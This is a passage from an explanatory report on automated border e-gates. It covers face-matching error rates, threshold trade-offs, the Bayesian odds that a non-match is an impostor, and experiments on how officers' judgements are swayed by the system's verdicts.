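# Automation bias and operator handling of false non-matches in biometric border control

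## What happens when a border gate cannot match a traveller's face?

An automated border gate, or e-gate, checks a traveller's passport and compares the traveller's face or fingerprints with a stored record. If every check succeeds, the gate opens and the traveller crosses the border without speaking to an officer. If any check fails, the traveller must see an officer, which border agencies call a referral. A common reason for referral is a non-match, in which the live face and the stored photograph are not similar enough for the system to count them as the same person.

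Most travellers whom the gate cannot match are the rightful holders of their passports, but have aged or were looking at the floor. Failing to match a genuine traveller is called a false non-match. But a non-match is also the gate's main sign of an impostor, a traveller using someone else's document. An officer therefore has to decide whether the gate made a mistake or the traveller is an impostor, already knowing the gate's result. The officer may show automation bias, the tendency to let an automated verdict replace one's own examination of the evidence. Long experience of false non-matches could instead lead the officer to dismiss the result as another error.

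Britain opened its first e-gates at Manchester and Stansted airports in 2008. More than 260 million passengers had used them by July 2020, according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's report *An inspection of ePassport gates June 2020 to January 2021*. Three years later, Neal (2024), in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*, counted 293 gates at 21 UK ports of entry and another five each at the British controls in Brussels and Paris.

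### From the passport reader to the verdict

The traveller lays the passport's photo page face down on a reader, which photographs it under visible, infrared and ultraviolet light. Software then runs quick tests for forgery. Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems*, a 2015 document from the EU's border agency, makes three of them mandatory: the check digits in the printed lines at the foot of the page must be correct, those lines must be fully visible in infrared, and the page must show no bright paper or traces of glue under ultraviolet.

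The reader uses the same printed lines to derive the key that unlocks the passport's chip. The software then traces the chip's digital signature back to the issuing country's certificate. Frontex's companion volume, *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), treats this electronic check as the primary one, since an intact signature shows that nobody has altered the stored photograph. The signature cannot show whether the photograph was a genuine likeness when the passport office accepted it. The system also checks that the traveller's nationality and age qualify for the gate, and it may query watchlists.

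After checking the passport, the gate compares the traveller's face with the photograph on the passport's chip. A camera takes a stream of pictures, at ten or more a second if the installation follows Frontex's advice. Software finds the face, crops it, rotates it until the eyes are level and passes on a frame of good enough quality. It converts that frame and the chip photograph into templates, which are numerical descriptions of a face, and computes a similarity score from the two. A score at or above a preset threshold is a match. In the UK gates, a failed face comparison keeps the exit door shut, while a document problem keeps the entry door shut, according to the operating procedures in the Home Office's *E-passport gates* (2019).

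In the process Frontex recommends, if the score is low, the camera takes another frame and the software compares again, until a frame matches or a timer runs out. A non-match is therefore usually the result of several failed comparisons. Retrying helps travellers who blinked, but it also gives an impostor more chances to be matched by mistake. The timer can also run out because the camera never got a usable picture, in which case the system has not really compared anything.

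The gate performs one-to-one comparison, or verification, which checks whether the traveller is the person identified in the passport. In one-to-many comparison, or identification, the system has no claimed identity to check, so it looks for a match by comparing the live face with every record in a gallery.

At the same threshold, a one-to-many search is more likely to produce a false match than a one-to-one check. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two different people once in every 1,000 comparisons. In a one-to-one check, an impostor who makes a single attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of a match. If the system instead searches 300 records for someone who is in none of them, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. A search therefore needs a much stricter threshold. It may also find no match because the gallery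 never held the traveller's record.

This could soon matter more in Britain. Euronews' *What travellers need to know about the UK's new contactless e-gates* (2026) reported that UK airport gates would become passport-free by early 2027, and Burt (2026), in *Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates*, reported that the first were already live at East Midlands Airport. A gate that doesn't read passports must get its reference photograph from somewhere other than the passport chip. The comparison is one-to-many if the gate finds the traveller's record by searching faces, and one-to-one if it uses some other identifier.

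Fingerprints play a smaller part. Since June 2009, EU passports have had to carry two fingerprints as well as a face image. In 2015 Frontex listed France and Hungary as relying mainly on fingerprints at their gates, and Spain, Estonia and Bulgaria as using them alongside the face. Fingerprints matter more in the EU's Entry/Exit System, which registers short-stay visitors from outside the EU. IDEMIA (2024), a company that sells border equipment, describes a first enrolment in which the visitor scans a passport at a kiosk, gives four fingerprints and a face image, and then goes to a staffed counter. Enrolment creates a record for later checks to compare against, but Macdonald (2026), in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, reported that authorities were switching the system off when passenger numbers overwhelmed it, and so collecting no biometrics. Fingerprint checks can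 also fail because of a badly placed hand, condensation on the sensor or sunlight on the glass.

### What the threshold does

A comparison system has two error rates. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between a person and their own record that end in a non-match. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that end in a match. Frontex uses the older names "false reject rate" and "false accept rate" for roughly the same things.

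Published error rates for border gates are only roughly comparable. *Facial Recognition at a Crossroads* (Israel, 2020), a study for a Canadian public-interest law clinic, counts failures to capture a usable face as part of the false non-match rate (FNMR), while Frontex normally leaves them out of its false reject rate. This difference alone can produce two different figures for the same gate.

For any given algorithm, reducing the false match rate increases the false non-match rate, and vice versa. In an invented example, ten genuine travellers score 58, 66, 71, 74, 79, 83, 86, 90, 93 and 96 against their own passports, and ten impostors score 12, 18, 23, 29, 34, 41, 47, 55, 62 and 72 against borrowed passports. The impostors do far better here than they would against a real system.

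| Threshold | Genuine travellers who get a non-match | FNMR | Impostors who get a match | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 60 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 70 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 80 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

No threshold can bring both error rates to zero, because the lowest score from a genuine traveller (58) is below the highest score from an impostor (72). Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. A better algorithm or camera would reduce the overlap between the two groups of scores.

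Border agencies set the false match rate (FMR) first and accept the false non-match rate (FNMR) that results. Frontex requires a threshold at which the FMR is 0.1 per cent or less, and says that the FNMR at that setting should not exceed 5 per cent, or 500 false non-matches per 10,000 genuine travellers. These are design limits from 2015, and the rates that gates achieve in practice have to be measured separately.

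The FMR is hard to measure on a working gate because nobody knows which travellers are impostors. Frontex suggests temporarily keeping the chip photographs of the last ten travellers and comparing each new live face with them as well as with the traveller's own. Any match with those ten photographs is false, because they show other people. Frontex recommends at least 30,000 such comparisons, which would yield about 30 false matches at the 0.1 per cent limit, enough for a usable estimate.

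One weakness of this method as a test of security is that it measures how often the gate wrongly matches a traveller with the person ahead in the queue. A real impostor has presumably chosen the passport of someone who looks similar, perhaps a sibling, and will on average score higher than a random stranger. An FMR of 0.1 per cent therefore does not mean that the gate stops 999 in 1,000 impostors.

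### Why the gate sends people to an officer

A referral may have nothing to do with the traveller's face. The UK government's advice page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, as updated in November 2026, lists other reasons: a damaged chip, the wrong page on the reader, a missing digital travel permission, a fault in the gate, a child whose relationship to the accompanying adult needs checking, or further enquiries about the traveller's identity or right to enter. Watchlist matches also lead to referrals.

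The share of rejections caused by face recognition failures varies by place and time. According to the operating procedures given to UK officers, it was up to 75 per cent. But when Neal's inspectors visited Stansted in May 2023, most of the referrals of EU passengers they saw came from old entries on Home Office systems about applications for settled status, some of which the Home Office had since granted. An officer therefore cannot determine the cause from the rejection alone.

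Even when the face is the reason, a low score carries no information about why it is low. Quite different situations can lie behind it:

- The camera got a poor picture. The traveller looked away from the screen, or kept on a hat, glasses or a face mask. Some EU countries told Frontex that strong daylight behind the traveller produced silhouettes and many rejections.
- The photograph is old. A ten-year passport can reach its last trip with a picture taken more than a decade earlier.
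- The traveller's appearance has changed, through weight, illness or simply growing up. A Home Office evaluation found that children aged 12 to 17 failed at the gates more often than any other eligible group, which a senior manager put down to how fast their faces change.
- The record is wrong. A clerical error has attached another person's picture or details to the traveller's file, which is easier to imagine in a central database than on a passport chip.
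- The traveller is an impostor with a genuine passport. Every document check succeeds, because there is nothing wrong with the document.
- Someone manipulated the photograph before the passport office accepted it, for instance by blending two faces so that both people could use the passport. The chip's signature is perfectly valid. If the blend leans too far towards one of them, the other may get a non-match.

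A forger may replace the printed picture and leave the chip unchanged. To catch this, Frontex recommends comparing the chip photograph with the one on the page, but warns that security features printed on the page may cause about 10 per cent of genuine documents to fail the comparison.

An officer can often resolve a poor capture with a simple request, such as asking the traveller to take off a hat. If the traveller is an impostor, or a genuine traveller who has lost thirty kilos since his passport photograph, the officer needs to look closely at his face and ask some questions.

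### The officers around the gate

In the UK, Border Force divides the work between three officers. The roving officer stands by the queue and watches people rather than a screen. This officer mainly does safeguarding, which means spotting children travelling alone, possible trafficking victims and anyone else who needs a closer look before reaching the gate.

The monitoring officer supervises the gates from a desk, with live CCTV of up to ten at once (five until 2017). The officer's system shows watchlist matches and displays a pop-up whenever a child aged 12 to 17 enters a gate and needs authorisation to continue. Frontex says that the monitoring station must display at least the overall result of the biometric check and should also show the chip photograph and the live image, which would let the officer compare the two without seeing the traveller in person.

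The referrals officer has both the traveller and the passport at the desk. *An inspection of ePassport gates June 2020 to January 2021* quotes procedures warning officers that they might not know exactly why the gate rejected someone, but by 2023 Neal found that a newer computer system showed them a reason code. The desk also has what Border Force calls Imposter Detection Equipment, a second face recognition system that compares the traveller with the document. The officer may therefore see a second automated result while reviewing the gate's decision.

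Other European countries split the job differently. Frontex describes an "operator", who monitors the gates remotely, and "assisting personnel", who deal with travellers in person. Research on how people work with these systems tends to be about operators in a looser sense, including both the officer at the screen and the officer who decides on referred travellers.

When biometric verification fails, Frontex guidance lets the operator decide how to proceed. The traveller *may* go to a manual identity check and, if necessary, to a second-line check, a further examination away from the main control. The guidance is stricter in other cases. A database hit that requires intervention *shall* send the traveller to the second line. An unreadable chip *should* do so too, and officers should treat it as a red flag. Frontex notes that some systems let the guard at the monitoring station simply accept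 a passenger who has failed face recognition. European guidance thus gives operators the most discretion after a failed match, which is how an impostor with a genuine passport would show up.

British guidance is firmer. The Home Office tells monitoring officers that their role is not that of a "machine minder" and that they can and should override the system when necessary. After a failed face match, the exit door stays shut and the monitoring officer must exercise discretion, the details of which the Home Office redacted from the published procedures. Where possible, the monitoring officer should tell the referrals officer why the passenger failed and pass on any specific concerns.

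Officers at the referrals desk must examine every referral "with special care". The inspectorate also quoted a stronger instruction, not shown in the Home Office's published text, that officers must always assume the gate has referred the passenger because he or she may be an impostor.

The government's guidance for travellers, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, instead lists a failed face check under "Identification error" and suggests that the traveller's appearance has changed or that they did not look at the screen. For most passengers this is the more likely explanation, and officers at the referrals desk see it confirmed repeatedly during a shift. That experience makes it harder for them to follow the instruction to suspect an impostor.

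### Automation bias, sensitivity and criterion

Automation bias can affect officers at either desk. A monitoring officer who sees "match" on the screen may not look at the two photographs. A referrals officer who knows the gate reported a "non-match" may start finding differences in a face that would otherwise have looked fine. Israel argues that face recognition is especially prone to this problem because it is right often enough that border officials trust it more than its real-world accuracy justifies. This argument is plausible, but it does not measure how officials behave.

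If an officer waves a referred traveller through because "the gates are always doing this", it would be odd to call the mistake deference to automation, since the officer has rejected the gate's result. But as with deference, nobody has properly examined the face.

Psychologists distinguish such habits from an inability to compare faces using two measures from signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty. Sensitivity is how well a person tells matching faces from different ones, and criterion is how readily that person answers "same" when in doubt.

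Suppose two officers each compare 100 genuine travellers and 100 impostors with the passport photos they present. Officer A answers "same person" for 90 of the genuine travellers and 30 of the impostors, and Officer B does so for 70 and 10. Both get 160 of 200 right, but A lets in three times as many impostors, while B wrongly doubts three times as many genuine travellers (30 against 10 in each case).

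The usual formula for sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) − z(F). H and F are the shares of genuine and impostor pairs, respectively, that the officer calls "same", and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For A this is z(0.9) − z(0.3), or 1.28 + 0.52. For B it is z(0.7) − z(0.1), or 0.52 + 1.28. Both come to 1.8, so the officers are equally good at telling faces apart. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is about −0.38 for A and +0.38 for B, and a negative value means the officer is readier to say "same". A third officer who answered "same" for 90 of the genuine travellers and 10 of the impostors would have a d′ of about 2.6 and a criterion of zero, and would be better at the task than A or B.

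The gate's errors have the same structure as an officer's. Its threshold works like a criterion, and the gap between its scores for genuine travellers and impostors corresponds to sensitivity. The threshold stays where an engineer sets it, but an officer's criterion can drift. If B's criterion drifted to A's after a long run of false non-matches, the number of impostors getting past the desk would rise from 10 to 30 in every 100, even though B's sensitivity had not changed.

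## How often is a non-match wrong, and what does it say about risk?

A non-match should worry an officer more if the gate rarely rejects genuine travellers or if many travellers are impostors. Researchers can measure, at least roughly, how often the gate rejects genuine travellers, but nobody knows how many travellers are impostors. Under plausible assumptions about both, more than 99 in 100 non-matches are false, but a traveller with a non-match is still about fifty times as likely to be an impostor as a randomly chosen traveller.

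Published error rates come from laboratory tests, the limits official guidance sets for designers, and counts at working gates. They measure different things, and the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest.

### Laboratory tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a large public test of face recognition algorithms. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs it does not release. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold that gives a chosen false match rate (FMR) and reports the false non-match rate (FNMR) at that threshold. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by Neurotechnology, which sells face recognition and takes part in the test, gives the results as of 19 October 2026, when NIST's table listed one algorithm from each of 451 developers.

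| Photographs compared | FMR | Lowest FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photo and an officer's webcam photo at the border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with the head turned at least 45° further in one photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two webcam photos from the border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Webcam photo and a photo from an unattended kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

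An e-gate compares a posed passport photograph with an unsupervised live picture, and none of these comparisons reproduces that exactly. The visa photos are reasonably similar to passport photographs. The kiosk photos are closer to what an unsupervised camera captures. Many show faces tilted downwards, some cut off part of the face, and some have other people in the background. A good gate's results would probably fall between the visa and kiosk results, which are far apart.

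FNMR also depends heavily on the algorithm. When both photos come from a webcam, the median FNMR is about 17 times the lowest. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that in March 2026 the algorithm in 112th place on this comparison had an FNMR of 1.08 per cent. A border agency may also be running software that is several years old. Grother (2026), the scientist who presents NIST's results, lists such legacy algorithms as a risk in the slide set *Face Recognition*. In one slide, algorithms from 2024 and 2025 easily match two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but two algorithms from 2014 fail to match them.

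An earlier NIST study came closer to airport conditions by using real border photographs. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) simulated 567 departing flights of 420 passengers each. The software compared each passenger's departure photo with a set containing one photo of every passenger from an earlier arrival in the United States. This was one-to-many comparison, so the results do not carry over directly to a gate that reads passports. The best algorithm missed 0.13 per cent of travellers, while NEC-3, one of the leaders of 2018, missed 1.29 per cent. With an average of six earlier photos per traveller, the best algorithm's miss rate fell to 0.02 per cent. A gate that relies on a passport chip cannot gain in this way, because the chip holds only one photo.

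### Planning figures

Frontex limits the FMR to 0.1 per cent for both fingerprints and faces, and the FNMR to 3 per cent for fingerprints and 5 per cent for faces. It also expects fingerprint sensors to fail to capture usable prints from up to another 3 per cent of travellers, because of disability or very faint prints. A fingerprint gate could therefore turn away almost 6 in 100 genuine travellers and still meet the guidance.

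The false non-match limits for faces look easy to meet given NIST's results. The median algorithm wrongly rejects fewer than 1 in 100 genuine pairs of visa and border photos, even at a threshold that allows only a thousandth of the false matches Frontex permits. At Frontex's looser threshold, it would wrongly reject even fewer.

NIST points out that the international standard reserves "false reject rate" and "false accept rate" for whole transactions, in which a traveller may have several attempts, while FNMR and FMR describe single comparisons. If the camera's first frame of a genuine traveller fails to match and the next one matches, that is one false non-match but no false reject. Frontex uses the transaction terms when setting limits for the algorithm's configuration, so it is unclear whether its 5 per cent figure applies to one comparison or to the traveller's whole visit to the gate.

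Frontex tells agencies not to rely on the supplier's performance figures. It recommends independent testing, error-rate checks at least periodically (it suggests once a year), and a log of the best similarity score, image quality and threshold for each face verification. An agency that kept such logs could calculate how often its gates returned a non-match and how close the scores were to the threshold.

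### Counts at working gates

Field measurements are much harder to find. In 2015, the EU planned to test border technology with real travellers at 18 crossing points in 12 countries. But data protection rules prevented the project from storing travellers' biometrics or comparing them with a database, according to the *Smart Borders Pilot Project Technical Report Annexes* (2015) from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases. The project team instead measured image quality and used it to predict how well a future system would match the images. Such predictions are useful for choosing a camera, but they do not show how many genuine travellers a gate would reject.

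One published count comes from New Zealand's 2013 trial of SmartGate+, a new face recognition gate, at Auckland Airport. Robertson, Guest and colleagues (2016) watched video of 18 hours of operation for *A Framework for Biometric and Interaction Performance Assessment of Automated Border Control*. In those 18 hours, 400 adult Australian and New Zealand citizens made 449 attempts to use the gate, which accepted 367 and rejected 82, or 18.3 per cent.

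In 33 of the rejections, the traveller had made an obvious mistake, such as not facing the camera (24 cases) or removing the passport before the gate had finished reading it (6). The researchers saw no mistake in the other 49, and attributed them to a system fault, maintenance or the traveller's ineligibility.

The 18.3 per cent figure is closer to what Israel calls the operational rejection rate, the share of travellers who end up in manual processing for any reason. It should not be quoted as an FNMR, because it includes passports that the gate couldn't read and people who were not entitled to use it. The sample is also small, so chance could have moved the result by three or four percentage points either way, and the technology is now 13 years old. One airport can't represent others either. Robertson and colleagues cite earlier results from several EU gates whose false rejection rates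 differed greatly.

The Auckland study is more informative about user error. Travellers made a noticeable mistake in 139 of the 449 attempts, and the gate rejected 33 of these (24 per cent). It rejected 49 of the 310 attempts without a noticeable mistake (16 per cent). Mistakes therefore made rejection more likely, but about three-quarters of the travellers who made them still got through, and most rejected travellers had apparently done nothing wrong. Attempts with an incorrect presentation took 26 seconds on average, compared with 10 seconds for those without errors.

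Robertson and colleagues describe the 33 rejections after obvious mistakes as correct because the gate had not received a proper presentation. That classification helps an engineer decide whether to fix the algorithm or the on-screen instructions, but for the officer at the desk, all 33 were genuine travellers whom the gate had turned away. The researchers assumed that everyone in the trial was genuine, so they could not measure false matches. They did see the gate accept six travellers who had looked away from the camera throughout the face check.

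### Why gates do worse than tests

Face recognition works best within what Grother calls a "capture envelope", a range of conditions that covers pose, lighting, sharpness, expression and anything that hides the face. On his slide, the head should turn or nod no more than 5 degrees from straight ahead. A tired passenger holding a bag and looking for the camera can easily exceed that. In NIST's results for turned heads, a difference of at least 45 degrees raises the median FNMR from 0.78 to 3.85 per cent, though the best algorithm's rate rises only from 0.14 to 0.24 per cent.

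A test also leaves out travellers who never give the camera a usable picture. In Auckland, 78 travellers did not stand on the footprints marked on the floor. The gate still accepted 54 of them for face verification, but the other 24 were out of the camera's range.

Ageing alone should cause few non-matches in adults if the gate runs a good algorithm. Passports usually last no more than ten years, and NIST has a separate test on police mugshots taken 12 or more years apart. Neurotechnology reports that the median FNMR in this test is 0.61 per cent, compared with 0.44 per cent for mugshots in general, and that the lowest FNMRs are almost the same (0.19 and 0.20 per cent). But mugshots are high-quality pictures taken under controlled conditions. An old photograph combined with a badly lit live image could be considerably harder to match, and Grother still lists long-term ageing among the remaining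 causes of error, along with very poor images, injury and childhood.

A modern gate with good lighting might have a lower rejection rate than the kiosk results suggest, because it can take several frames and use a less strict threshold than NIST does. Only the gate's own logs could show whether its rate is lower, so an officer should not conclude from a low FNMR in a brochure that a particular non-match must be serious.

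### Who gets more false non-matches

*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report by the Federation of American Scientists, finds that face recognition makes more errors on Black people, women, East Asians and older people. This finding covers errors in general, but the distinction between false matches and false non-matches is important for border control because they have different causes and harm different people.

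False match rates vary between groups even when every photograph is excellent. An algorithm trained on few faces from a group may give two strangers from that group a higher similarity score. Israel reports that even leading algorithms wrongly recognised images labelled "Black women" 20 times as often as images labelled "white men". That figure covers only false matches, so it does not show that Black women get 20 times as many non-matches at the gate.

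False non-matches depend much more on the picture. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed or fair skin overexposed, and that a camera at a fixed height sees very tall and very short people at an angle. Either problem lowers a genuine traveller's similarity score. Two airports using the same algorithm could therefore see different gaps between groups if one has better lighting or a camera that moves up and down.

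To measure differences by origin, NIST compares airport arrival photos with good portraits of the same people. It then divides the highest FNMR for any region of birth by the lowest, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the FNMR is the same for all regions. Region of birth is only a rough guide to skin tone. The ratio also needs to be read alongside the rates themselves, since rates of 0.1 and 0.3 per cent give the same ratio as rates of 3 and 9 per cent.

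Grother and colleagues found in their flight simulations that many algorithms missed women somewhat more often than men, though the difference was smaller or absent in the more accurate algorithms. A low overall miss rate also limits how large the difference can be. If an algorithm misses 0.13 per cent of travellers and half the travellers are women, its miss rate for women cannot exceed 0.26 per cent, even if every missed traveller is a woman.

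The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for small groups. A group that makes up 2 per cent of travellers could have a miss rate as high as 6.5 per cent without pushing the overall rate above 0.13 per cent. The agency would then be sending about one in 15 members of that group to the desk.

The failures of 12- to 17-year-olds at British gates suggest that age has a clearer effect among young travellers. NIST's border photos include nobody under 12, so an agency cannot use error rates from those photos to predict what would happen if it opened its gates to younger children.

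### From error rates to the chance of an impostor

An officer at the desk needs to know what proportion of travellers who get a non-match are impostors. This depends on how common impostors are as well as on the error rates.

Let r be the share of impostors among travellers whose faces the gate checks. A share r(1 − FMR) of all travellers are impostors who get a non-match, and a share (1 − r)FNMR are genuine travellers who get one. The chance p that a traveller with a non-match is an impostor is the impostors' part of the total:

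p = r(1 − FMR) / [r(1 − FMR) + (1 − r)FNMR]

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 travellers use the gates and 10 are impostors, so r is 0.01 per cent. Suppose also that the FNMR is 2 per cent and the FMR is 0.1 per cent. The gates would then give a non-match to about 2,000 of the 99,990 genuine travellers and to nearly all 10 impostors. About 10 of the roughly 2,010 people with a non-match would be impostors, so p is about 0.5 per cent.

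Of every 200 non-matches, 199 are false. Even so, a non-match raises the chance that a traveller is an impostor about fiftyfold, from 0.01 per cent before the face check to 0.5 per cent. An officer would be right to say that a non-match is nearly always the machine's error and, if the gate has no other information about travellers, that those with a non-match are by far the most suspicious in the hall.

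The factor of fifty is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that an impostor gets a non-match (99.9 per cent) divided by the chance that a genuine traveller does (2 per cent). A non-match multiplies the odds that the traveller is an impostor by this ratio, so the officer can know how much it should increase suspicion without knowing how many impostors there are.

A match lowers the odds that the traveller is an impostor. In the same example, about one matched traveller in 10 million would be an impostor.

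If the FNMR falls to 0.5 per cent, the gates reject about 500 genuine travellers instead of 2,000, and p rises to about 2 per cent. The following table repeats the calculation with some of the published rates, keeping the invented figure of 10 impostors in 100,000 travellers and an FMR of 0.1 per cent. (A stricter FMR would make almost no difference to p, because practically all the impostors get a non-match anyway.)

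| FNMR | Genuine travellers with a non-match | Chance that a non-match is an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (NIST's lowest, visa and border photos) | 140 | 6.7% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 5% (Frontex's ceiling) | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 13.17% (NIST's median, kiosk photos) | 13,170 | 0.08% |

Even with the best algorithm in the table, 14 out of 15 non-matches are false. But a non-match from a gate using that algorithm deserves far more attention than one from a gate with kiosk-quality pictures. An officer who learned the job on old equipment may not notice that non-matches now deserve more attention, since most of the people at the desk will still be genuine.

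Knowing the reason for a referral also makes a large difference. Suppose a gate rejects 18.3 per cent of genuine travellers for all reasons, as in Auckland, and practically every impostor. If officers know only that the gate rejected someone, the odds that the person is an impostor rise by a factor of about five and a half, to roughly 1 in 1,800. If they also know from the gate that the document was fine and a clear picture of the face failed to match, they have much stronger evidence.

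The share of non-matches that come from impostors can also vary between groups of travellers. If one group has an FNMR of 1 per cent and another 3 per cent, and 1 in 10,000 people in each is an impostor, then about 1 in 100 non-matches in the first group comes from an impostor, against 1 in 300 in the second. Members of the second group are sent to the desk about three times as often, although each of their non-matches is weaker evidence against them.

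### When the impostor looks like the passport holder

The calculation so far uses an FMR for random strangers, but real impostors can choose a lookalike's passport. Frontex notes in its glossary that such rates normally assume "passive impostor attempts" by people who have not tried to resemble anyone.

Even sharing only sex, age group and country of birth makes a false match more likely. Grother shows that for one algorithm, at a threshold with a nominal FMR of 1 in 33,000, the FMR was about 1 in 24,000 for two men aged 20 to 35 who were both born in Poland. For two men of that age born in Ghana, it was about 1 in 1,550, some 20 times the nominal rate. These pairs were chosen at random, not for their resemblance. Identical twins, the extreme case, score high enough for the gate to match them as if they were one person.

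No published match rate exists for impostors and the lookalikes they choose, but the formula shows the effect of different guesses. The example below again has 100,000 travellers, 10 impostors and an FNMR of 2 per cent, but replaces the FMR with the share of these impostors whom the gate matches.

| Share of impostors the gate matches | Impostors with a non-match | Chance that a non-match is an impostor | Chance that a match is an impostor |
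|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.5% | 1 in 9.8 million |
| 30% | 7 | 0.35% | 1 in 33,000 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 in 11,000 |

If the gate matches 30 per cent of impostors, a non-match still raises the odds that the traveller is an impostor about 35-fold, instead of fiftyfold. A match loses far more of its value as evidence, because it no longer makes an impostor very unlikely. If the gate matches 90 per cent of impostors, a match barely lowers the probability from the 1 in 10,000 that applied before anyone reached the gate. If it matched 98 per cent, the same share as for genuine travellers, the officer would learn nothing from either result.

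Lookalikes also make the officer's job harder. An impostor who gets a non-match may have narrowly missed the threshold, in which case the officer sees a face that resembles the photograph quite well.

### The number of impostors is unknown

A border agency can count the impostors its officers catch, but not those the system matched or those an officer admitted after a non-match, unless they are discovered later. If officers treat non-matches as machine errors, they will catch fewer impostors, and the agency may conclude from its records that there were few to catch.

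Grother and colleagues expect deliberate attacks and chance attempts by the wrong person to be "very small percentages of all attempts", but give no figure. The chance p that a non-match is true depends heavily on r, the share of travellers who are impostors. With an FNMR of 2 per cent and an FMR of 0.1 per cent, p is 0.05 per cent if one traveller in 100,000 is an impostor, and nearly 5 per cent if 100 in 100,000 are. For a non-match to be as likely true as false, about one traveller in 50 would have to be an impostor. That is hard to believe at an ordinary airport, so the conclusion that most non-matches are false does not depend on knowing r precisely.

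The value of r will also vary. It may be higher on a route that smugglers use or among passports that are easy for thieves to sell, and impostors may avoid the gates altogether if they think an officer is easier to fool. An agency could try to estimate r by thoroughly checking a random sample of arriving travellers, whatever result the gate gave. But if one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor, officers would have to examine 30,000 people to find about three, even if they never made a mistake.

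## Do people follow the system's verdict when they compare faces?

People who see a system's verdict before comparing two faces lean towards it, whether it is right or wrong, but they also overrule many correct verdicts. An officer can therefore believe a false non-match and stop a genuine traveller, or overrule a true one and admit an impostor.

The evidence comes from laboratory and online experiments that all have similar designs. A participant sees two face photographs labelled "same" or "different" and decides whether they show one person or two. Some labels are wrong. A "different" label on two photographs of one person corresponds to a false non-match, and a "same" label on photographs of two people corresponds to a false match.

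### Right labels, wrong labels and no verdict

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human-computer interaction in face matching*, designed their task to resemble the work of an officer supervising e-gates. Thirty students at the University of Kent each judged 210 pairs of faces, each made up of a posed portrait and an ordinary student ID photograph. In 195 pairs, both photographs showed the same person. The other 15 were mismatches, showing different people with similar hair colour, face shape and eyebrows.

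A coloured label in the corner of the screen read "same", "different" or "unresolved". It was right for 60 per cent of the pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the remaining 20 per cent. The "unresolved" label represented cases in which a gate cannot match a traveller and refers them to an officer.

Fysh and Bindemann ran the experiment three times, each with 30 new students. In Experiment 1 they told the students to ignore the labels. In Experiment 2 they told them that most labels were right but some were wrong, so they should check every pair carefully. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

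| Experiment and type of pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| 1, different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| 2, same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| 2, different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels influenced the students even in Experiment 1. The gap between correctly and wrongly labelled pairs was wider in Experiment 2, although the two experiments did not differ significantly on the wrongly labelled pairs.

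The "unresolved" column shows how the students did without a verdict, which helps separate the label's effect from the difficulty of comparing faces. In Experiment 2, students rejected 34 per cent of matching pairs wrongly labelled "different", but they also rejected 26 per cent of unresolved matching pairs, so the label accounts for only about 8 of the 34 percentage points. A wrong "same" label had a larger effect, raising the share of mismatches that students missed from 31 to 52 per cent. Fysh and Bindemann infer that operators are less likely to notice a gate's false match than its false non-match.

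In Experiment 2, a correct "different" label barely helped students spot mismatches. They spotted 70 per cent of the mismatches with that label and 69 per cent of the unresolved ones. This is discouraging for border control, because a correct "different" label is equivalent to a gate giving an impostor a non-match.

One possible reason is that the "different" label was wrong about four times out of five. Each student saw it on 39 matching pairs and only 9 mismatches, because matching pairs were far more common overall. "Same" was right on 117 of 120 pairs. Border gates produce the same imbalance. But the students received no feedback, so they could have noticed the imbalance only by trusting their own comparisons.

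In Experiment 3, Fysh and Bindemann tried to make the students trust the labels. The first 140 pairs had no wrong labels, and for the first 70 of these the students were told after each answer whether they were right. The last 70 pairs had the same mixture of labels as before. In that final block, accuracy was 25 points lower with a wrong label than with a right one on matching pairs, and 39 points lower on mismatches.

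The 39-point drop is the most striking result in the paper, but it is also among the least reliable. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch in the final block, so the accuracy figure for those pairs rests on 30 answers, and one different answer would have moved it by more than three points. The difference between the 25-point and 39-point drops was not statistically significant. The figure for matching pairs is much more reliable because each student judged 13 wrongly labelled ones.

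Students also did poorly on unresolved pairs in Experiment 3. They got 88 per cent of the matches right but only 40 per cent of the mismatches, compared with 74 and 69 per cent in Experiment 2. The 40 per cent is imprecise because there were few unresolved mismatches. Still, officers who have to decide without a verdict can evidently make errors too. In the first two blocks, when the labels were entirely reliable, students did better on mismatches labelled "different" than on unresolved ones. A correct non-match verdict may therefore help people who have learned to trust the labels.

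### Over-reliance and under-use

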